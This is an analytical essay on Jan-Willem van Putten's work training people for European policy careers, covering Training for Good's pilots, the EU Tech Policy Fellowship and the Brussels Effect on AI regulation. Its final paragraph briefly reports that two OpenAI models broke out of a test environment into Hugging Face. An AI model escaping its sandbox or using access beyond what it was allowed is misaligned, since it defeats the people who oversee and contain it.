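# Jan-Willem van Putten and the training of people for AI policy careers in Europe

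## From EA Netherlands to Training for Good, 2021 to 2022

Jan-Willem van Putten is a Dutch non-profit founder whose organisations train people for careers in public policy, including European policy on artificial intelligence. In 2021 he co-founded Training for Good (TFG), which a year later began to train graduates in Brussels and place them at think tanks working on new technologies. The European Union was then negotiating the EU AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, which it adopted in 2024. According to *Training for Good*, a profile by Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that gave TFG its first grant, some former trainees went on to advise members of the European Parliament and key institutions on the Act. The profile cites the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to shape law and company conduct elsewhere, to explain why this might matter outside Europe. The author Rutger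 Bregman went further in *After 10 Years of Writing, It’s Time to Take Action* (2024), published by the School for Moral Ambition, and credited the trainees with significant contributions to the Act, though he is not an independent evaluator, since he co-founded the School with van Putten.

Most of this work grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Its members debate causes, charities and careers on the EA Forum, the public site where van Putten published most of his writing on this subject. Much of their career advice is based on career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that increase a person's later influence. By this reasoning, a junior job that does little good in itself can still be a sensible choice if it leads to a better one.

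### EA Netherlands

Van Putten came to effective altruism with a background in consulting. WISE's short biography, *Jan-Willem van Putten*, lists over three years at the firms OC&C and EY Parthenon. He had also founded several non-profits and social enterprises in education. He then appears as director of EA Netherlands, the movement's national organisation. He seems to have taken over an existing organisation. *Testing an EA network-building strategy in the Netherlands* (Ellen, 2017) dates EA Netherlands' registration as a charity to January 2017 and names two full-time employees, Remmelt Ellen and Sjir Hoeijmakers. Giving What We Can's *Sjir Hoeijmakers* describes Hoeijmakers as a co-founder.

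EA Netherlands was a small operation. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* reports that 45 people completed an introductory course in 2021, when there was one city group and one university group. The 2022 figures are 400 completions, three city groups and thirteen university groups, but that growth came after two full-time organisers were hired in February 2022, when van Putten had already left.

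While van Putten was director, EA Netherlands ran a series of workshops for people somewhat older than the movement's usual recruits, with an average age of about 35. Three of the 25 participants committed to considerable life changes, which he described as pledging large amounts of money and switching into high-impact roles. He reported this in the comments under Training for Good's launch post, where a reader had asked whether people over 30 could be persuaded to change careers. He called the result "a good sign of tractability" and added that there had been no control group.

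This is weak evidence. The participants had answered an advertisement aimed at Dutch speakers who wanted to do more good, so some of them may have been about to change course anyway. Three in 25 is 12 per cent, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 31 per cent. Van Putten also counted commitments, and did not report how many people had kept them a year later.

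A second project was a ten-month "Impact Challenge" at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which he and a small group linked to EA Netherlands launched in January 2021. Civil servants attended two workshops on policy impact and decision-making, then worked in teams on improvements to the ministry itself. *Guiding civil servants to Improve Institutional Decision-Making* (Gotoh, van Putten, Iftekhar and colleagues, 2022) reports that 38 civil servants joined, in six teams, and that more than half dropped out, especially the younger ones. Those who answered the final survey rated the programme 3.8 out of 5, but the response rate was 53 per cent, and people who finish a course tend to be those who like it.

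Participants gave their highest score, 3.6, to the new network they had gained, but gave 3.0 to "enabling better decisions during the policy process", which was close to the project's purpose. The winning team proposed regular red teaming, in which colleagues attack a plan to find its flaws, and the ministry began to try this on two internal strategies. The organisers remained unsure how much difference the project had made. They concluded that it should have been shorter and that participants' managers should have promised the time in advance. They also wrote that the experience had helped van Putten create TFG's first policy careers programme.

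### The case for a training organisation

By the summer of 2021 van Putten was attending the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders, matches them and gives seed grants to new charities. It received over 2,000 applications that year; 27 people completed the two-month course, which led to five new charities. Van Putten met Cillian Crosson and Steve Thompson there. Crosson was a former primary school teacher who had also trained volunteers for a student mental health service. Thompson had spent more than ten years in corporate training and joined them half-time. Their seed grant of $175,000 was the largest of the five and nearly a third of the $537,000 total.

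The three founders signed the launch post and published it on 6 October 2021, although they later dated the launch itself to September. Its argument starts from two shortages. Surveys of the movement had found over 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted a career that did a lot of good, and many of them could not find one. The founders saw this as a waste and a threat to the movement, since people who find nothing useful to do tend to drift away. The lack of roles also weakens the case for recruitment, because there is little point in persuading more people to join if the newest members have nothing to do.

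The other shortage was of people with particular skills. Here the founders relied on Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to the movement's causes. Money had grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well, which the movement called a "funding overhang". TFG would train the kinds of people Todd thought were needed: researchers who could think up very large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them.

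The unused people could not simply fill the empty posts. Four in five members of the movement were under 35, and many were still choosing a career. A short course will not turn a recent graduate into someone who can run a $100 million project. The founders' plans partly allowed for this. Alongside programmes for underused members, they proposed to bring experienced professionals into the movement and to make people who already held valuable positions more effective in them.

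The evidence that training works was not very strong either. In the best study the founders cited, the charity Animal Advocacy Careers compared a nine-week online course with one-to-one advice calls. The results weakly suggested that the calls did slightly more per participant and that the course was slightly more cost-effective. The founders accepted that training might not be the best answer to either shortage, but they thought it was worth spending a year to find out whether it worked, because the gains would be large if it did.

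### Choosing the pilots

The founders treated their first year as an "exploration year", putting learning ahead of direct results. They began with a list of more than 40 possible programmes, drawn from Charity Entrepreneurship's suggestions, posts on the EA Forum and their own brainstorming. They scored each idea on seven weighted criteria.

| Criterion | What the founders asked | Published weight | Share if rescaled to 100 |
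|---|---|---|---|
| Trainability | Can we successfully train people in this? | 27% | 25.7% |
| Ease of monitoring and evaluation | Are the measures of success clear? | 17% | 16.2% |
| Personal fit | Does it suit the founders' experience? | 15% | 14.3% |
| Feedback time | How soon will we know whether it worked? | 14% | 13.3% |
| Theory of change | How credible are the steps from training to impact? | 12% | 11.4% |
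| Ease of recruitment | Can we find enough suitable participants? | 12% | 11.4% |
| Neglectedness | Do others already train people well in this? | 8% | 7.6% |

The seven published weights add up to 105 per cent. Rounding them to whole numbers could shift the total by at most three and a half points, so at least one weight is probably a mistake. The harm may be slight, because if the founders used these weights, the excess raised every programme's score by the same factor and did not change the ranking. Otherwise, the published list does not quite describe the model they used to choose the pilots.

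The balance of the weights matters more, because credibility of the theory of change and neglectedness, the two criteria closest to how much good a programme would do, carry 20 of the 105 points. The other 85 go to whether the founders could run the programme, fill it and measure it. Rough calculations of expected impact came only at the next step, for the ten highest-scoring ideas, from which the founders picked four. This approach is defensible for a year meant for learning, and the founders said openly that they had chosen the four largely because they would make good tests. But an idea with a large and slow effect, as policy work often has, could be eliminated before anyone estimated the size of that effect.

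The four pilots were these:

- a course in salary negotiation for people "earning to give", who take well-paid jobs in order to donate much of the pay
- a programme on careers in the civil service, for students and recent graduates
- a week-long retreat to introce executives with ten or more years' experience to effective altruism
- a course in grantmaking

Van Putten's figure of three in 25 was meant to support the plan for the retreat. The founders thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that they would abandon at least one of the four plans.

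Van Putten, Crosson and Thompson announced the EU Tech Policy Fellowship on the EA Forum on 30 March 2022, midway through the exploration year. The fellowship was neither one of the four programmes nor on the launch post's list of possible later ones, but TFG's future would soon depend on it.

### Six programmes dropped

On 15 November 2022 the same three founders wrote in an update that Training for Good had run about seven programmes and was giving up six of them. Van Putten was more involved in some of the six than in others. The contributor lists in EA Forum's *Training for Good* name only Crosson on the calls for applicants to the negotiation course and the Red Team Challenge, Crosson and Thompson on the call for coaching, and van Putten first on the posts about European policy.

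Thirty-five people took the salary negotiation course in February 2022 and rated it 9.1 out of 10. Their self-rated confidence in negotiating rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5. Yet the founders were unsure whether the course had done net good. Some participants might have been better suited to working directly on an important problem, and higher pay gave them a reason to stay in their current jobs. Others might have been able to earn and donate far more as traders or entrepreneurs, and the course might have kept them in jobs with less earning potential.

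This is a valid objection, and satisfaction scores could not have revealed it. Pay is easy to measure, which helps a programme in a scoring model that rewards measurability, but a higher salary in the wrong job is no gain by the founders' own standards. At launch, they forecast that the course would send an extra $20,000 to $22,000 to effective charities. The update includes no figure to compare with that forecast.

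The grantmaking course went worse. About ten people took part for six weeks, and the founders judged the pilot largely unsuccessful, mainly because most participants had no money to give away and so no real grants to practise on. Conversations with working grantmakers had also left the founders unsure whether anyone needed such a course. They also wrote that a regranting programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had probably done more to spread funding decisions across many people than their course could.

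FTX was collapsing when they published this. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the staff of the exchange's main grantmaking arm for such work had resigned on 10 November, five days before the update appeared. The founders had dropped the course earlier, so their reason may have been sound at the time. The collapse weakened the case for TFG itself more than the case for dropping the course, because 80,000 Hours had named the creation of FTX as one cause of the funding overhang, and the overhang was half of the founders' argument for a training organisation.

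The other four programmes ended for less specific reasons:

- Impactful Policy Careers, a workshop on planning a career in policy, ran for two days in December 2021 and for four weeks in March 2022. Several participants moved to policy jobs that the founders considered better, and gave the workshop a substantial share of the credit. Former trainees and interns took it over, so it outlived TFG's involvement.
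- The Red Team Challenge brought together 35 people in ten teams to criticise important ideas within effective altruism. Some of the teams published their critiques.
- Capacity Ventures, a three-day online bootcamp for aspiring entrepreneurs, had about ten participants, all of whom had reached the final stages of selection for Charity Entrepreneurship's own programme.
- Subsidised coaching went to 20 leaders and promising individuals, at a price that clients set according to their means. Training for Good's *Apply for Professional Coaching* had promised to measure the impact, but the update reports only who the clients were.

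The retreat for experienced professionals is not on the list. TFG therefore did not test Van Putten's hunch about mid-career professionals, and he returned to it later, at the School for Moral Ambition.

### The turn to fellowships

From September 2022, TFG would run only fellowships: the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists, and a third not yet announced. All three were meant to help people in the first five years of a career, including career changers, get entry-level jobs in fields that are unusually hard to enter.

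Part of the reasoning was that three people had spread themselves over too many projects. The founders also thought the first EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which had placed seven people at European think tanks, was worth much more than everything else they had tried.

The rest of the case is for running a fellowship rather than a workshop. People who attend a workshop get advice, but they still have to apply for jobs, get them and do them well. A fellowship that arranges the first post removes several of those steps, so there are fewer points at which people can drop out. It also shows results sooner, since within about six months the organisers can see whether fellows are receiving offers of permanent work. The founders also believed they could run a fellowship without being experts in policy or journalism. They needed to find promising openings, persuade organisations to take fellows, and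 choose the right people, and they considered themselves unusually good at the second of these.

The founders also argued that it was worth moving some of the movement's members into neglected careers, even without proof that those careers were better. They reasoned that each additional person adds less when too many pursue the same few careers, and that nobody knows for certain which careers are best. This argument supports variety in general but does not single out EU technology policy. To justify that choice, they relied on their belief that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that European law could influence how it develops.

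TFG had arranged the seven placements and paid the fellows a stipend. The placements showed that think tanks would accept TFG's candidates on those terms, which was useful to know, but not that anyone would hire the fellows afterwards. Six fellows were still in the middle of four-month placements when the update appeared, so the founders chose their direction before their own six-month test had finished. They were probably right that the fellowship was the best of the seven programmes, but the others were weak.

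In the launch post, the founders said that by September 2022 they expected to see more trainees entering high-impact careers, better career plans, and greater impact from people already in valuable posts, in each case "when comparing the outcomes of programme participants with similar control groups". Otherwise, they would consider abandoning training or closing down. The update, published two months after the deadline, reports no such comparison for any programme. It gives attendance figures, ratings, job changes and participants' own views of what had helped them. The founders did not explain what had happened to the control groups, and they did not expect to write up detailed lessons from the six discontinued programmes in the near future.

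With ten or 35 participants, even a well-matched control group would have missed anything but a very large effect, and a programme that its organisers replace after a few weeks is hard to study at all. But a fellowship that turns away good applicants has a natural comparison group in the people who only just missed a place, and the update includes no plan to follow them. The founders planned instead to estimate each fellow's expected lifetime impact, subtract what that person would have achieved anyway, and credit TFG with a share of the difference, all of which requires judgement. They acknowledged the danger of motivated reasoning and said that they would commission an external review in the second half of 2023 and publish it by default.

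## Advice on policy careers in Europe

While Training for Good (TFG) was still testing its first programmes, van Putten and Crosson (2022) published *4 lessons from EAs working in European policy*, a post on where in European policy a newcomer might do the most good. It drew on a two-hour event with about ten members of the effective altruism movement who worked in policy, including a British civil servant and the founder of a European think tank. The event was part of the pilot of Impactful Policy Careers, TFG's career-planning workshop. Van Putten and Crosson meant the post to start a discussion and asked readers not to change their minds too much because of it.

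They were right to be cautious. Ten people is a small sample, and they chose the four points that had surprised them, which makes for an interesting post but may leave out familiar advice that matters more. The post also advertised the next round of the workshop.

### The four lessons

Some of the experts thought advocacy organisations struggle to find people who can write proposals a government might adopt, especially on animal welfare. These people need to know how laws are made (for instance, which amendments to an EU law are possible), what is politically acceptable at the time, and how to present an idea so that it appeals to officials and members of parliament. People usually learn this by working in a parliament or the civil service, or by studying law. Van Putten and Crosson therefore suggested that would-be campaigners might start there and move to advocacy later. Three years later,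 commenting on *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble* (Joris, 2025), Lauren Mee of Animal Advocacy Careers similarly said that most non-profits want lobbyists who have worked inside the institutions.

Their next lesson was that more people should consider party politics. Few do, because most who try will fail. Van Putten and Crosson responded with an argument from 80,000 Hours that someone with a degree and some savings can take the risk of choosing the path with the highest expected impact, even if it will probably not work out. If being elected would do a hundred times as much good as a safe job, a one-in-fifty chance of election is worth twice as much as the job. It is hard to know whether the multiple is a hundred or ten, and they gave no estimate. They also pointed out that failed candidates can still influence ministers and members of parliament as advisers, and that party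 work builds a network that is useful elsewhere.

The third lesson was that a civil servant can become the government's expert on a neglected topic. AI was their main example, followed by animal welfare and biological risks. Because other officials paid these topics less attention, someone who already knew a fair amount could quickly become the person to ask. Ambitious officials also change departments often, so someone who stays can build trust and have more influence than their rank suggests. Generalists can also become experts by specialising after they join the civil service.

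Staying in one position for long may be difficult at the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws. According to *EAs interested in EU policy* (2023), a guide to the Commission's traineeship by an official who had completed it, the personnel department contacts people who have spent four or five years in the same position. AI also gets much more attention than it used to. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed 40 contract posts at the Commission for work on AI, with a deadline of 8 September 2026.

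People who share the movement's concerns may still be rare there. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a guide that current and former Commission officials published on 1 February 2026, roughly estimates that two dozen work across the EU institutions; the Commission alone employs about 32,000 people. The officials thought that most of the fields they discussed had only one or two people with these concerns. They did not name the exception, but AI seems the most likely.

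The last lesson was to explore before choosing a path. It came more from TFG's trainees than from the experts, as many trainees had discovered jobs they had not previously considered. The workshop was also meant to encourage this exploration. By the autumn of 2022, former trainees and interns were running it, and it took 16 to 20 hours over four weeks. Participants scored possible careers against weighted criteria, wrote out the steps by which a job might lead to better policy, and questioned people who worked in the field. One of the new trainers, Jana Wilke, had joined a political party in 2020 and won a city council seat the next year, according to the call for applicants, *Back by popular demand* (2022). Her case shows that people can win at least local office quickly, although she had entered politics before she took the workshop.

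About 70 people took part in that round. MvK, Jacobs and Jana W. (2023), in *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series*, reported that 27 answered the final survey. Fourteen, about half of the respondents but only a fifth of all participants, had changed their short-term career plans, and 16 had changed their long-term plans or how they thought about them. The organisers acknowledged that the respondents were the more active participants. They hoped to look up participants' careers on LinkedIn about six months later. In November 2024 a reader asked whether they had done so, and nobody had answered under the post.

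### Choosing a party

Van Putten and Crosson's advice on which party to join is easier to dispute. They suggested that someone whose views fall between two parties should consider joining the more conservative one. They argued that people who want to change things tend to gather on the left or liberal side, so one more of them makes a larger difference in a more conservative party. The advice applies only to people who could honestly join either party, which makes it less cynical than it may sound.

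But in the same post, Van Putten and Crosson warned that parties promote members they see as loyal and "safely within party boundaries", and that someone who has changed parties once may find it hard to change again. A person who joins a party to shift its positions therefore has less freedom to do so than the argument assumes. The newcomer may be more unusual in the conservative party but also less able to act on that difference.

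Joris had much the same theory when he arrived in Brussels for a week on a programme run by Animal Advocacy Careers. He expected green politicians to have animal welfare well covered, so that working with less progressive parties would achieve more. He changed his mind after learning that one of the European Parliament's leading members on animal welfare did not seem to have thought much about whether insects can suffer. He now saw a lot of room for assistants who work for sympathetic politicians. One week in one policy area cannot settle the matter, but it shows the weak point in the advice, which is that a party can be full of people who care about a problem and still have no one who asks which measures would help most.

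Working among less sympathetic colleagues can also be hard on a person. A commenter under the 2026 guide described idealistic Commission officials who moved to less sympathetic departments for the same reason, to make more of a difference. The friction there could amount to harassment, and those who hid their values had to play a role that was bad for them and sometimes for their team. This could easily be worse in a party, where members expect loyalty to a shared programme.

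Van Putten and Crosson also favoured parties with a good chance of governing. Members of such parties are more likely to become ministers or ministers' assistants, and large parties have more say in parliament on issues that do not divide people along party lines. This is sensible, but a large party has more people competing for each post, and in a coalition a small party may hold the relevant ministry. Governments can also change several times during a political career, so the party that looks strongest when someone joins may be in opposition by the time they have any influence.

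The argument also depended on AI safety being uncontroversial at the time. In January 2022, van Putten and Crosson described it as a topic the large press mostly ignored, so a well-informed member might persuade colleagues without opposition. A commenter on an older guide, *AI policy careers in the EU* (Langosco, 2019), had similarly argued that others would follow the first member of the European Parliament to know AI safety well, as long as the topic stayed uncontroversial. Colleagues' support is harder to count on now that the EU has a law on AI and companies have a lot to lose from it.

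Finally, they advised would-be politicians to be cautious about affiliating too strongly with effective altruism until they understood how it could affect their chances of being elected. There is a fair case for this, since most voters have never heard of the movement, its members disagree about a lot, and the label may tell people less about a candidate than a list of policies would. The collapse of FTX ten months later gave candidates another reason to be wary.

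Van Putten and Crosson justified the caution by its effect on votes, but if voters would think differently of a candidate because of the affiliation, that is some reason to tell them. Party colleagues have an even stronger claim to know, because the post also mentions the benefits of several like-minded people in a party coordinating to influence its agenda. Colleagues who discovered such a group later could reasonably feel deceived. Van Putten and Crosson did not tell anyone to lie, but they should have said that a candidate can leave the label off a leaflet while answering questions about it honestly and being open about funding and organised cooperation.

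### Who suits policy work, and who can afford it

Van Putten's later comments on the EA Forum dealt more with people than with particular jobs. In 2022, in a discussion of admissions to elite American universities, another member argued that well-roundedness was generally a drawback in effective altruism, which needed people devoted to intellectual work. Van Putten thought this might be true of some people, mainly in academia, but not of most. He had found that well-roundedness predicted success among his most successful friends in policy, consulting and private equity. People do well in these jobs if they quickly understand social norms, persevere and can handle complicated social situations, and he thought they partly learned these skills through sport, student boards and jobs at university.

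He admitted that this was not scientific proof. He looked only at successful friends, so he could not tell how many well-rounded people had failed, and as a former consultant he may have had a particular kind of success in mind. The traineeship guide supports his view, at least for the Commission. It lists communication, a willingness to network and some skill at office politics among the main requirements.

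Someone else in the discussion raised a better objection: hobbies and volunteering take money and time, so selecting for them can amount to selecting for wealth. Van Putten cared about this problem too. In April 2022, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) warned that the movement's new money could look wasteful and self-serving, and could cloud its members' judgement. Van Putten shared some of these worries, but he welcomed Rosenfeld's remark that funding could open careers to people from different backgrounds, and applied it to many other jobs. He thought decent wages, and stipends for people changing careers, would help those who had grown up believing they must provide for their own financial security. He knew plenty of people from lower-income families who had turned down such careers because of the money.

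He expected this to bring in more talent and a wider range of ideas, and to make the movement less elitist. Elitism was also a practical concern, because outside organisations often asked him where TFG and effective altruism stood on diversity. Wages and stipends are also easier to defend than the free dinners and retreats that troubled Rosenfeld. Another commenter there thought lavish perks might put off people whose relatives were struggling.

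The Commission's traineeship illustrates his worry. In 2023 it paid about €1,300 a month for five months in Brussels, and estimates of the share of trainees who stayed on ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. Someone with savings can take that risk far more easily than someone without. TFG's fellowship would pay a stipend, but if its selectors gave much weight to sport and student boards, they could undo part of the stipend's benefit to people without savings.

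### Inside or outside the institutions

In an online talk on 5 April 2023, van Putten was due to argue that policy work may be highly tractable, partly because government budgets are so large, and to apply this argument to AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health. The 2026 guide, written by officials, makes much the same case with examples from the Commission, where some of the officials' colleagues have almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft law or over tens of millions of euros a year.

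People can influence policy without being senior. In a comment on Joris's post on 31 March 2025, van Putten wrote that he had heard of several people under 30 with a relatively large influence on AI and biorisk policy in the Commission, perhaps because these were newer areas. He gave no names or details. Similarly, according to Langosco's interviews, two or three fairly junior officers may draft a given piece of legislation. These are examples of success, though, and one of the three sympathetic officials whom Joris met did not think he had achieved anything in two years.

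The 2026 guide's explanation is that influence depends on being in exactly the right unit at the right time, and that most Commission jobs have fairly little impact. This goes further than van Putten and Crosson's advice to specialise, because an AI expert in the wrong unit may have little to decide. Outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter, so the officials urge applicants to speak to insiders before choosing.

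In the same comment, van Putten asked why Joris had said so little about think tanks and non-profits, and about the member states and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Joris replied that food poisoning had made him miss the day with the non-profits, and that he was unsure about the Council. The other guides are more positive about working in national government. Langosco thought that starting there might be the more robust choice, partly because moving from national government to the EU is easier than the reverse. National civil servants also staff the Council's working groups, where most amendments are drafted. The traineeship guide calls this route underrated and suggests that an official amending a law from a national ministry could sometimes have more influence on the final text than the official who wrote the first draft in Brussels.

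The main disagreement is over think tanks and advocacy. Mee told van Putten that an extra person inside the institutions was harder to replace than an extra applicant to a think tank, and that a few years inside would make that person more valuable to a think tank later. The 2026 guide also says that the next person to join will often add more in the civil service than in outside advocacy. Van Putten and Crosson's first lesson tends to support this view, but two months after publishing it they announced a fellowship that would send people to think tanks.

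The case for working inside the EU institutions first is good, but it depends on getting a job there. The Commission's general entry competition, held in 2026 for the first time since 2019, offered 1,490 places on a reserve list from which the institutions recruit. If about 25,000 people applied, as in 2019, about 6 per cent would make the list. EU Policy Careers, the account that posted the 2026 guide, expected many more applicants and thought only about a third of those listed would be hired, which puts the chance of a permanent job below 2 per cent. Those odds are poor for someone who needs a first job in policy, whereas a think tank can hire without holding a competition.

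Nobody in these discussions had measured which route does more good. Vasco Grilo, who attended the same programme as Joris, guessed that in over 90 per cent of Commission posts, someone who gave a tenth of their salary to a shrimp welfare charity would have over 90 per cent of their impact through the donation. Mee disagreed strongly and thought Grilo wanted more certainty than policy work can offer. Grilo replied that he could not be confident either way without detailed estimates of what policy jobs achieve, which neither of them had.

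## How the EU Tech Policy Fellowship worked, 2022 to 2024

The EU Tech Policy Fellowship prepared people for jobs inside and outside the EU institutions. All fellows took the same course and the same training in Brussels. Some then spent several months at a think tank or similar organisation, while others had a month's help applying for jobs at the European Commission, in party politics or elsewhere in European policy. Only EU citizens could apply for the 2022 and 2023 editions, and TFG expected many of them to be recent graduates or students close to graduating. Van Putten was the contact for applicants, but he had announced the programme with Crosson and Thompson, so he did not design it alone.

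### Selection

Applicants to the first edition had 20 days to send in a form. The next steps were a test task of one to two hours and an interview of 30 to 60 minutes with Training for Good (TFG) and the potential host. TFG consulted applicants and hosts, and matched them according to the applicants' skills and the hosts' needs. Someone who impressed TFG could still go without a placement if no host had suitable work.

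Training for Good lengthened the selection process for the 2023 edition. Applicants sent in the form by 11 December 2022, completed a round of small tasks, then did a two-hour task and a personality test before the interview. The process was due to last until early March.

In 2022 TFG's description of the ideal candidate began with excellent academic records and relevant extracurricular activities. In 2023 TFG dropped both and asked for ambition to do as much good as possible, a passion for technology, grit, and the ability to work under pressure. The change may have been fairer to people who had to earn money while studying. But grit is hard to judge from a few hours of tasks, and interviewers can easily mistake confidence for it.

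### The course and the training in Brussels

The 2022 study group met online for six weeks from 18 July, with about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion each week. Fellows could fit this around a job or a degree. They then spent a week in Brussels attending workshops and guest lectures and meeting people who worked in policy. TFG paid for their travel, food and accommodation.

Training for Good's *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, a draft, puts the total at about 60 hours. The study group accounts for 30 of these, which leaves about 30 for the week in Brussels. The draft divides the time between three subjects:

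- AI governance (60 per cent, or about 36 hours) covered near-term harms such as discriminatory algorithms, the longer-term safety of AI as capable as people, military uses, conflict between great powers, and the market for computer chips.
- EU policymaking (20 per cent, about 12 hours) covered the institutions, how to write a policy proposal, competition law, the Brussels Effect, and how the EU makes laws, with the AI Act as the example.
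- Cybersecurity (20 per cent, about 12 hours) covered the basics and its role in international conflicts.

Thirty-six hours is enough for a survey of AI governance, but not for much depth in any part of it. The 12 hours on policymaking look too few, because Van Putten and Crosson had reported two months earlier that advocacy organisations struggled to find people who knew how laws are made. Reading about AI does not teach that.

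The 2023 edition was better in this respect. TFG added a week in Brussels in June, before the study group, mainly to help fellows understand how the city's policy world works and set their own goals. In a second week, in September, fellows were to use what they had read to develop a policy proposal. A fellow from the first cohort, commenting under the announcement, praised the individual support and the chance to see AI governance in practice in Brussels. The recommendation sounds sincere, but it comes from one person and is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

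### Placements and help with applications

The hosts in 2022 included The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, both think tanks, and the Dutch NL AI Coalition. Each fellow placed with a host was to have at least one assignment with clear goals and to join team meetings, in person or remotely. The other fellows received workshops on choosing a career, feedback on their CVs and applications, interview training, and mentoring from people in policy.

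TFG changed the programme's length and pay several times. *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* (Jan-Willem and Training for Good, 2023) gives the details for the winter 2024 round. The summer 2024 round was already a project of Talos, the organisation that split off from TFG that year. A dash marks details missing from the call for applicants.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Winter 2024 | Summer 2024 |
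|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5 months | Up to 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Study group | 6 weeks | 6 or 7 weeks (TFG gave both) | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Training in Brussels | 1 week | 2 separate weeks | 10 days | 7 days |
| Placement | About 3 months | About 5 months | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Monthly stipend | €1,250 to €1,750 | €1,750 to €2,250 | Up to €2,250 | €2,000 |
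| Eligibility | EU citizens | EU citizens with a bachelor's degree | – | EU citizens strongly preferred, normally with a bachelor's degree |
| Selection | Form, test task, interview | Form, small tasks, two-hour task and personality test, interview | – | – |

The largest change came in 2023, when the maximum stipend period for fellows on placements rose from four months to six. This raised the most a typical fellow could expect from about €7,000 to €13,500. The longer placements also gave hosts more reason to take someone on, since a newcomer may need weeks to become useful.

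The changes were less favorable to fellows who wanted to apply for jobs directly. In 2022 and 2023 they could receive a one-month stipend while they looked for work. By winter 2024 TFG had replaced this option with a "training track" that included coaching, and the call for applications mentioned a stipend only for placements.

### Biological risks and the word "EAs"

Under the first announcement, a reader whose contacts were mostly synthetic biologists asked whether the fellowship would suit them. The organisers replied that biological risks could count as risks from emerging technology, but that they had decided to focus the placements, and therefore the training, on AI and cybersecurity. They said they would reconsider after the first round and might expand the programme.

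The focus made sense for a first attempt, because biology would have needed its own readings, lecturers and hosts, and a cohort of this size could not easily have supported a separate course. But the same was true of cybersecurity, which took up a fifth of the draft curriculum, so TFG probably also thought AI more urgent or better suited to the hosts it could find. TFG did not add biology in 2023, when it described the fellowship as mainly about AI. Van Putten does not seem to have thought biology a poor field for young people, since he later named biology and AI as areas where some of them had influence in the Commission.

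TFG also changed how it described the people it wanted to help. In March 2022 the programme aimed "to provide EAs with the ambition" to shape European AI policy. In November it aimed to help "talented ambitious, altruistic individuals". TFG did not explain the change. Van Putten and Crosson had already advised would-be politicians in January to be careful about the EA label, and outside organisations had been asking van Putten about diversity, so the FTX collapse that November is not the only possible explanation.

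The new wording made only a limited difference. TFG kept a sentence about "great EA candidates" in its reasons for running the programme, and it still wanted fellows committed to reducing the worst risks facing humanity. It had never required applicants to belong to the EA movement. The 2023 invitation might have made people outside the movement feel more welcome, but it still appeared on the movement's own forum.

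### The reasons for the fellowship

TFG gave much the same reasons in both announcements, without data. It believed that European tech policy was hard to get into and that people who got in could influence it for the better. The low odds of getting a permanent Commission job support the first claim. The second is more doubtful, because influence at the Commission depends so much on being in the right unit. Fellows could learn which units mattered during several months at a think tank, but only if they met people who knew.

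TFG also thought that many good candidates from effective altruism never applied for tech policy jobs because they lacked the skills, contacts or confidence. Help with CVs and interviews is a direct and fairly cheap response. But people had to get through the fellowship's own selection first, and someone who can complete a form, several tests and an interview with a possible employer is already fairly good at applying for jobs. TFG did offer information sessions and, in 2022, individual calls for people who were unsure whether to apply. It could have checked whether it was reaching the people it had in mind by asking successful applicants which policy jobs they had already applied for.

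The founders expected that help would make the biggest difference at the start of a career. A first job brings contacts and experience that make the next one easier to get, so a little help at 23 could matter for decades. But graduates often change their minds, and one who moves easily into policy may leave it just as easily. An ambitious graduate with a strong interest in AI might also have found a policy job a year later without TFG. Van Putten's workshops at EA Netherlands had given him some reason to think that older people, who would have brought more experience, could change careers too.

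The argument for stipends is better. In 2023 TFG offered fellows a third to three-quarters more a month than the Commission paid its trainees, for a placement of similar length. In 2022 it also promised to take individual circumstances into account. This would have helped people who could not live on their savings, whom van Putten wanted to help. Placements also let fellows try policy work before committing to it, although a fellow who disliked working at a think tank might still have enjoyed working in a ministry.

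In November 2022 TFG added a reason specific to Europe. It argued that AI could pose a catastrophic risk, that EU policy could be a particularly important way to influence the technology, and that many people in AI safety were neglecting it. The claim about neglect still looks right, as few people in the EU institutions share the movement's concerns. But the case for working on EU policy also depends on whether EU rules change what the leading AI companies do, ideally outside Europe as well, since most of those companies are American.

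### The Brussels Effect in AI

EU rules can spread beyond the EU when companies follow them everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, or when other governments copy them. TFG's draft curriculum taught this effect using the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

There is good reason to expect the first kind of effect for the most advanced AI models. They are very expensive to train, and a developer usually sells the same model around the world, so if EU law makes the developer test it for dangerous abilities, users in other countries benefit too. The reason is weaker for software that sorts job applications, because a company can sell a different version in Europe or leave out a feature there.

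Some evidence fits this. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed and are implementing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties under the AI Act. Since August 2025 they have also given the Commission's AI Office information about their models and discussed how to reduce the risks. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

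Signing a code does not show that a company behaves differently because of it. Some developers may have signed because they already followed most of it, and the Commission has an interest in presenting its code as a success. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If he was right, the Commission had no early warning of a serious incident despite a year of dialogue.

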